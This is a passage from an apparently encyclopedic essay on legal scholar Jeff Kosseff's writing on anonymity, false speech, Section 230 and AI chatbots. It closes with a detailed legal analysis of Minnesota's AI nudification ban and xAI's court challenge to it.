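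Kosseff concluded that the right to speak anonymously should be strong but not absolute. Citron had earlier proposed "traceable anonymity", in which platforms would have to make it possible to identify and sue abusers. This would help victims whose attackers would otherwise leave no usable records. But the same records could also expose whistle-blowers through a court order, a leak or a hack. Taken together, the positions in Kosseff's first two books leave some victims with nobody to sue, because the platform is immune and even a victim who meets the courts' test may be unable to identify a writer who has hidden well enough.

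### False speech

Kosseff's third book, *Liar in a Crowded Theater* (2023), takes its title from a line by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes. In *Schenck v. United States* (1919), the Supreme Court ruled against a man who had distributed leaflets criticising the draft. Holmes wrote that free speech would not protect someone "falsely shouting fire in a theatre and causing a panic". The Court has since considerably narrowed the government's power to punish speech. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), officials may punish speech as incitement only if it is meant to produce imminent lawless action and likely to do so. But people still quote Holmes to justify restricting speech they consider harmful.

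Law & Liberty's *Free Speech Beyond the Marketplace*, a review of the book, retells two of these cases from March 2020. Waylon Bailey of Louisiana joked on Facebook, referring to a zombie film, that sheriff's deputies had orders to shoot "the infected", and deputies arrested him under a terrorism law. A judge compared the post to shouting fire in a theatre, but an appeals court reversed the ruling, and a jury awarded Bailey $205,000. In Wisconsin, a sheriff's office threatened to charge 16-year-old Amyiah Cohoon with disorderly conduct after she wrote on Instagram that she had COVID-19. No tests had been available on her first trip to the emergency room, when her doctor thought she probably had the disease, but she had tested negative on her second. A court ruled in her favor.

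The familiar argument for protecting such speech also comes from Holmes, who wrote later in 1919 that the best test of truth is whether an idea can win acceptance in "the competition of the market". Kosseff admires the argument but thinks it is incomplete, because people do not have equal access to an audience and listeners are not always rational or even interested in the truth.

He therefore adds other reasons for caution. What counts as true can be uncertain or change, as advice about COVID-19 did. A court refused to hold the publisher of *The Last Chance Diet* liable for a reader's death partly because experts had disagreed about the diet's safety. The law also has to leave room for small errors. The rapper Eminem won a libel case over a song about a childhood bully because the man had bullied him, even if some details were wrong. Defending a lawsuit is expensive, so new penalties would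 hurt people with little money most, including many the rules were supposed to help. Whoever wins the next election also inherits the power to decide what is false. In a 2023 podcast interview, the Technology Policy Institute's *Freedom of Speech in the Digital Age with Professor Jeff Kosseff*, Kosseff said it made no sense to fight authoritarianism by weakening the First Amendment.

In the same interview he rejected the label "absolutist". He accepts penalties for perjury, lying to federal agents, fraud and false advertising, and for defamation that meets the high standard the courts have set. He opposes adding to these categories whenever a new kind of falsehood causes alarm. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, replied in *Book Review* that Kosseff gives too little weight to how much speech the law already restricts. Gerstell found Kosseff's legal case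 persuasive but saw room for new laws that stay within the First Amendment. In 2018, for example, the Supreme Court said that states may ban messages meant to mislead voters about voting procedures.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein would go further. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Liars in High Places*, he argues that the government should be able to regulate dangerous health falsehoods and doctored videos, even when the videos are not defamatory. People may act on a lie before anyone can correct it. Kosseff's point about uncertainty is a strong argument against fines and arrests, as the Cohoon case shows, but a weaker one against requiring platforms to label falsehoods, which Sunstein also supports. A mistaken label does some harm, but nobody goes to jail and readers can still see the post.

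Kosseff would rather reduce people's appetite for lies. He wants the government to correct falsehoods openly and admit what it does not know. He also recommends teaching media literacy and civics, supporting libraries and local news, and prosecuting people who break the law even if a lie inspired them to do it. He thinks platforms should explain their moderation policies, but doubts that this alone would improve their decisions.

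In *The Not So Free Marketplace of Ideas*, Gowda (2024) argues that these remedies may be nearly impossible to carry out. Distrust of government also comes from inequality, failed foreign policy and deadlock in Congress, which more candid health advice won't fix. Subsidies may not save local newspapers from the economic forces that are closing them. Gerstell makes a similar complaint but doesn't blame Kosseff for the lack of a good solution. Their criticism weakens the book's hopeful final part more than its main argument, because even if better schools and newspapers would do little about misinformation, prosecutions would not necessarily do more.

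Law & Liberty's reviewer objected instead that Kosseff was too gentle with officials. Kosseff blamed a "botched rollout" for the outcry over the Biden administration's short-lived Disinformation Governance Board, while the reviewer thought people had good reason to fear it. Kosseff was less forgiving of officials who press platforms to delete lawful posts. He wanted the government to be free to answer speech it thinks false, but not to hint at regulation if a platform leaves that speech up, and he urged Congress to define which kinds of pressure are forbidden. He had hoped the Supreme Court would draw the line in *Murthy v. Missouri*, but in 2024 it ruled that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue and left the question open.

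### A worldwide decline

In that 2023 interview, Kosseff said that free speech in the United States was in "pretty good" shape but that a "free speech recession" might be coming. Mchangama and Kosseff (2026), in *The future of free speech*, treat the recession as well under way worldwide. Jacob Mchangama runs a Vanderbilt University think tank, also called The Future of Free Speech, where Kosseff is a senior legal fellow. Their book first describes how protection for speech grew in the twentieth century, through rulings such as *Brandenburg* and laws such as Section 230, and then how governments began to reverse that growth.

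Much of the evidence comes from democracies. Conklin, in *A Review of The Future of Free Speech*, highlights a 2018 French law that lets judges remove misleading claims before an election, and a 2023 British law that makes it a crime to send false information intended to cause harm. *The Future of Free Speech* argues that such laws often hurt the people they should protect. Soon after Britain banned inciting racial hatred in 1965, it used the law against members of the Black Power movement. In Germany, about a third of the people who have lost platforms or invitations since 2022 over allegedly antisemitic posts were Jewish.

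They also argue that censorship does not achieve its own aims, since extremism in France grew as the country tightened its speech laws. But rising extremism is also a reason for governments to pass such laws, so this is weaker evidence than the cases of misuse, which show what officials did with their powers.

Michael Conklin, who teaches business law, admired the book but questioned its central claim. He argued that there is no objective scale for adding up gains and losses in free speech across countries, and that a new restriction in one place may coincide with new freedom in another. He also wanted a clearer line between censorship by governments and moderation by private companies, which have their own right to choose what they publish. That distinction matters especially for Kosseff, who spent years defending platforms' freedom to remove posts. The book criticises companies for removing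 too much, which is consistent with his earlier work if he is asking for voluntary restraint rather than for the law to impose it.

The authors' proposals mostly avoid compulsion. *New book calls for a global recommitment to free speech* (2026), from The Future of Free Speech, lists transparency, decentralisation, legal safeguards and counterspeech, which means answering bad speech with more speech. Decentralisation would leave any one company or government with fewer decisions about speech. The authors use Taiwan as a national model, crediting it with resisting disinformation without giving up its democratic principles. Their example of counterspeech is Daryl Davis, a Black man who befriended members of the Ku Klux Klan and persuaded more than 200 to leave. They acknowledge that hateful and false speech can do "real harm", but they think censorship usually does more harm.

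## Artificial intelligence and the move to Minnesota, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and lawyers soon began to argue over whether Section 230 would protect the company if the chatbot libelled someone. Kosseff does not appear to have taken a clear public position on that question, but Cox and Wyden, who wrote the statute, have. Cox said in 2023 that Section 230 "will not be a defense" for ChatGPT, because it protects a service only if the service did not help create the disputed content, according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026). Wyden agrees, according to Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill*.

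Their reading relies on the statute's phrase "another information content provider". Section 230 defines such a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A chatbot composes new sentences, so its maker seems at least partly responsible for creating them. Jess Miers took the opposite view in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). People who think the statute can apply point out that the user writes the prompt and that other people wrote most of the text the company trained the model on. That argument is strongest when a chatbot repeats a passage from a website and weakest when it accuses a real person of a crime that no source mentions.

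Immunity for accusations invented by chatbots would leave victims worse off than immunity for social networks does. Someone libelled in a Facebook post can at least try to sue the person who wrote it, but a libel made up by a chatbot has no such writer. The law professor Eugene Volokh warned, in a paper quoted by Reason, that immunity in such cases would cut off "any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". Fortune (2025) reported that no court had ruled on the question by October 2025.

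Kosseff has written about AI in two other fields, the law of war and the First Amendment. On the law of war, he and Joseph Hatfield wrote the 2026 conference paper "Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Neutrality in Armed Conflict", which University of Minnesota Law School lists among his articles. Neutrality law, much of which dates from 1907, forbids countries at war from moving troops or munitions across a neutral country's territory, but does not require the neutral country to close its telegraph cables to them. Neither rule clearly covers an army that rents an AI model running in a neutral country's data centre.

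### The Silha Center

In 2026 Kosseff left Annapolis for the University of Minnesota, where he became Silha Professor of Media Ethics and Law and director of the Silha Center, part of the university's journalism school. Otto and Helen Silha endowed the center in 1984. Its staff train journalists and newsrooms in law and ethics, publish analyses of media law and hold a public lecture each year. In press freedom cases, they also file amicus briefs, in which outsiders to a lawsuit advise the court. Kosseff's predecessor, Jane Kirtley, came to Minnesota in 1999 after running the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which gives journalists legal help.

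In this job he returned to the press law he had practised at Covington & Burling. Reporters were calling before he had started. The Silha Center lists three interviews from his first weeks. The earliest, on 29 July, was about a lawsuit that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had filed against Minnesota two days before. The other two were for a Techdirt article on the Ninth Circuit's August ruling about Section 230 and about a woman who had used a racial slur and was appealing her disorderly conduct conviction.

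### Minnesota's nudification law

The lawsuit concerned software that alters pictures of real people to make them appear nude. In February 2026 three women told a committee of the Minnesota House that a man they knew and trusted had used such software on their photographs. One said he had taken a family picture from her private Facebook account and made pornographic images and videos of her and more than 80 other women. Another missed two months of work and went into debt while she helped identify and warn the rest.

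Laws against sharing such pictures are of limited use to people in this position. More than half of victims do not know who made the images, according to testimony cited in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Minnesota's legislators therefore targeted the companies that supply the tools. The House passed the bill 132 to 1 and the Senate 65 to 0, and Governor Tim Walz signed it in May. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), a Reuters report, calls it the first ban of its kind in the country.

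The law covers any website, app or other service that lets a user "nudify" an image. Nudifying means showing an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original image did not show, realistically enough for a reasonable viewer to believe it belongs to that person. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026) lists the intimate parts as "the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast". The law exempts work that depends on a human creator's substantial skill and judgment, such as careful editing in Photoshop.

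The state attorney general can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows such a use. The company, not the user, pays the penalty, and victims can also sue for damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). At the maximum, a thousand forbidden images could cost a company $500 million.

xAI makes Grok Imagine, which generates and edits pictures and videos. One estimate cited in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) is that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days after an editing feature launched, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The company says it forbids users to nudify real people and enforces the rule. It did not dispute that the state may combat fake nude images of people who never agreed to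 them. Its complaint was that the law also reaches shirtless men, people in swimwear and satire. One of its examples, according to Gizmodo, was a picture of the politicians J.D. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers.

### Kosseff's first reading

In the July interview with MPR News, *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, Kosseff called the law's aim "noble and worthy" but thought xAI had strong arguments. The law applied regardless of what the company knew or how hard it had tried to prevent abuse. Its definition of an intimate part was very broad, and satire of public officials was not safe from it. He thought the most important point was probably that the law applied even if the person in the picture had consented, unlike many other laws on intimate images.

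He also thought Minnesota had a better case than California. In 2025, a court had largely blocked California's law against deceptive election material, including AI-made pictures of candidates. That law regulated political speech, which gets especially strong protection. Fake intimate images are easier to regulate, and he saw no debate about regulating such images of children.

In their August brief, the state's lawyers answer most of these points, with mixed success. They concede a good deal about the law's breadth. They say it does not apply to a photograph of a swimmer who chose to wear a Speedo, but does apply if software puts a fully dressed man into one. They reason that people should decide how much of themselves to show. This principle is coherent, but it covers many pictures that few people would call nude. The lawyers suggest that Minnesota's Supreme Court could interpret the definition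 more narrowly.

They claimed that the law "fully exempts parody and satire", because nobody would take a parody for fact. But the law depends on whether a viewer would believe that the body part is real, and an obvious joke can still show a convincing chest. The state's lawyers gave the example of a satirist, who they said could depict a male politician as a shirtless strongman as long as he did not use an automatic tool. If the law exempted all satire, the choice of tool would not matter, so Kosseff has the stronger argument on this point.

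On consent, the state replied that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. That works for couples exchanging photographs but not for a patient who wants to see how she might look after breast reconstruction, since there is nothing yet to photograph. xAI had objected to the lack of an exception for medical images.

### Whose speech is it?

Kosseff was most interested in whose First Amendment rights were at stake. An AI image involves the company that built the model, the user who typed the prompt and anyone who looks at the result. He thought companies clearly had rights in expressive technology. The Supreme Court has also long recognised a right to receive information, so a law could violate the rights of viewers who had no part in making the image. He guessed that courts would weigh all these interests and take years to give clear guidance.

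The state's lawyers argued that xAI had no speech of its own to defend, because Grok Imagine is a tool and xAI itself had described the output as images "that users create". They also said xAI could not speak for users who want to make nudified images, because it bans the practice and has sued some of them for it. The argument is clever, but it oddly implies that a company that welcomed nudification would have a better right to challenge the law than one that tried to prevent it.

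The same view of Grok as a tool affects how strictly a court should examine the law. A law that restricts speech because of its content usually faces strict scrutiny, which means the government must show that it has chosen the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling goal. Few laws survive this test. A content-neutral law only has to serve a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Minnesota's lawyers said the easier test applied because the law regulates what a product can do. They cited rulings that treated code for printing guns and for unlocking DVDs as functional, and one that allowed a product liability claim against the maker of a chatbot app.

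A DVD unlocker works the same way whatever film is on the disc, but Grok Imagine breaks Minnesota's law only if the finished picture shows certain parts of a person's body. Finding a violation therefore requires looking at the content, which makes strict scrutiny more likely than the state acknowledged. The state's lawyers argued that the law would survive anyway, because xAI could switch off the offending feature and leave the rest of the program alone.

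The state had a stronger procedural argument. xAI wanted the court to block the law before anyone had enforced it, so it had to show that the law's unconstitutional uses were substantial compared with its legitimate ones. The First Amendment does not protect child sexual abuse images or obscenity, and xAI had reported that in 2026 it suspended 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. It offered no comparable figures for the lawful pictures it feared losing. A few sympathetic examples, such as the sumo wrestlers, may not be enough.

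### The rulings

The trial judge, Donovan Frank, decided the early motions without ruling on any of this. xAI sued on 27 July, almost three months after Walz signed the bill, and asked for a temporary restraining order two days later. Frank denied the request on 31 July, and the law took effect the next day. He took xAI's delay as a sign that the harm was not immediate, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page that tracks the case.

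On 4 September Frank also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law during the lawsuit. He again relied on the delay and found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State". He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, MPR News (2026) reported. xAI had meanwhile changed Grok in Minnesota, according to eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, and Frank considered those changes in deciding whether the company needed emergency relief. In July Kosseff had described xAI's position: it could not offer the technology there at all under such penalties. The changes suggest that it had other options, but they don't show how many lawful pictures its users could no longer make.

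xAI appealed the same day. Frank then declined to suspend the law during the appeal, according to Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, so the company put the same request to the Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota and six other states. On 2 October that court granted it and put the law on hold. The appeal was still pending when Kosseff wrote about it on 4 November.

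The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, so it is poor evidence of how the judges will rule on the First Amendment. But it was not routine, because earlier in 2026 the same court had reversed an injunction in another free speech case on the ground that the people who won it had not proved irreparable harm. Frank had refused xAI's request for the same reason.

### What must an AI company know?

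In *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* (2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, Kosseff calls fake nude images "a very real online harm" but notes that some people think the First Amendment forbids Minnesota's way of dealing with them. He writes that the appeal may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable.

Courts have faced that question with older media. The Supreme Court rejected strict liability for a bookseller in *Smith v. California* and for libel in *Gertz*. The bookseller faced a criminal charge and Minnesota's penalty is civil, but libel suits are civil too. A penalty of half a million dollars per picture would also worry most companies more than a short jail term would worry a bookseller.

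xAI can also use *Smith* to get around its lack of figures. The bookseller won even though the Constitution did not protect the obscene books, because strict liability also threatened the sale of lawful books. By that reasoning, even if Minnesota shows that most nudified pictures are unlawful, xAI can still argue that fear of the penalty will make companies block lawful pictures too, such as swimwear or medical images.

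The state's lawyers gave strict liability one paragraph in a brief of almost 40 pages. They argued that xAI plainly knew how to identify and count illegal uses of Grok, had failed to stop them, and could not "play the proverbial ostrich". This criticism of the company may well be fair, but the law does not require the state to prove fault. A small developer who did not know that a customer had defeated his filters would face the same maximum penalty.

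Two of the state's precedents have the same weakness. Its lawyers cited *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), in which the Supreme Court allowed film and music companies to sue the makers of file-sharing software because suing every user was impractical. The Court based that liability on evidence that the software makers had set out to encourage copying. The state's lawyers also cited a 2020 decision by Minnesota's Supreme Court upholding the state's ban on "revenge porn", which applies to people who intentionally share a private sexual image when they know, or should know, that the person in it does not consent.

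The best argument for Minnesota is that an AI company has far more control over what it offers than a bookseller, who could only read his stock or refuse to carry it. xAI designs Grok Imagine, can test it before release and can disable a feature, so a heavy penalty might lead to better safeguards and not just fewer pictures. The state also argued that the injury happens when the software makes the image, before anyone shares it. A rule that gives companies time to remove a picture after a complaint, like the one Congress adopted for social networks in the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, would come too late to prevent that injury.

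The timing also makes the bookseller's rule hard to apply to AI. A bookseller can learn what is in a particular book before he sells it, but Grok Imagine returns a picture within seconds, usually before any employee sees it, so a company would almost never know about a particular image in time. If the state had to prove that the company knew, the law would have little effect. A court or legislature could instead require proof that the company knew its product readily made such images and released it anyway. Negligence would be easier to prove, since the state would only have to show that the company had failed to take reasonable precautions, much as Citron proposed for platforms. Either standard could apply to a company that ignored an obvious danger, but a company would have a defence if one determined user had defeated its good safeguards.
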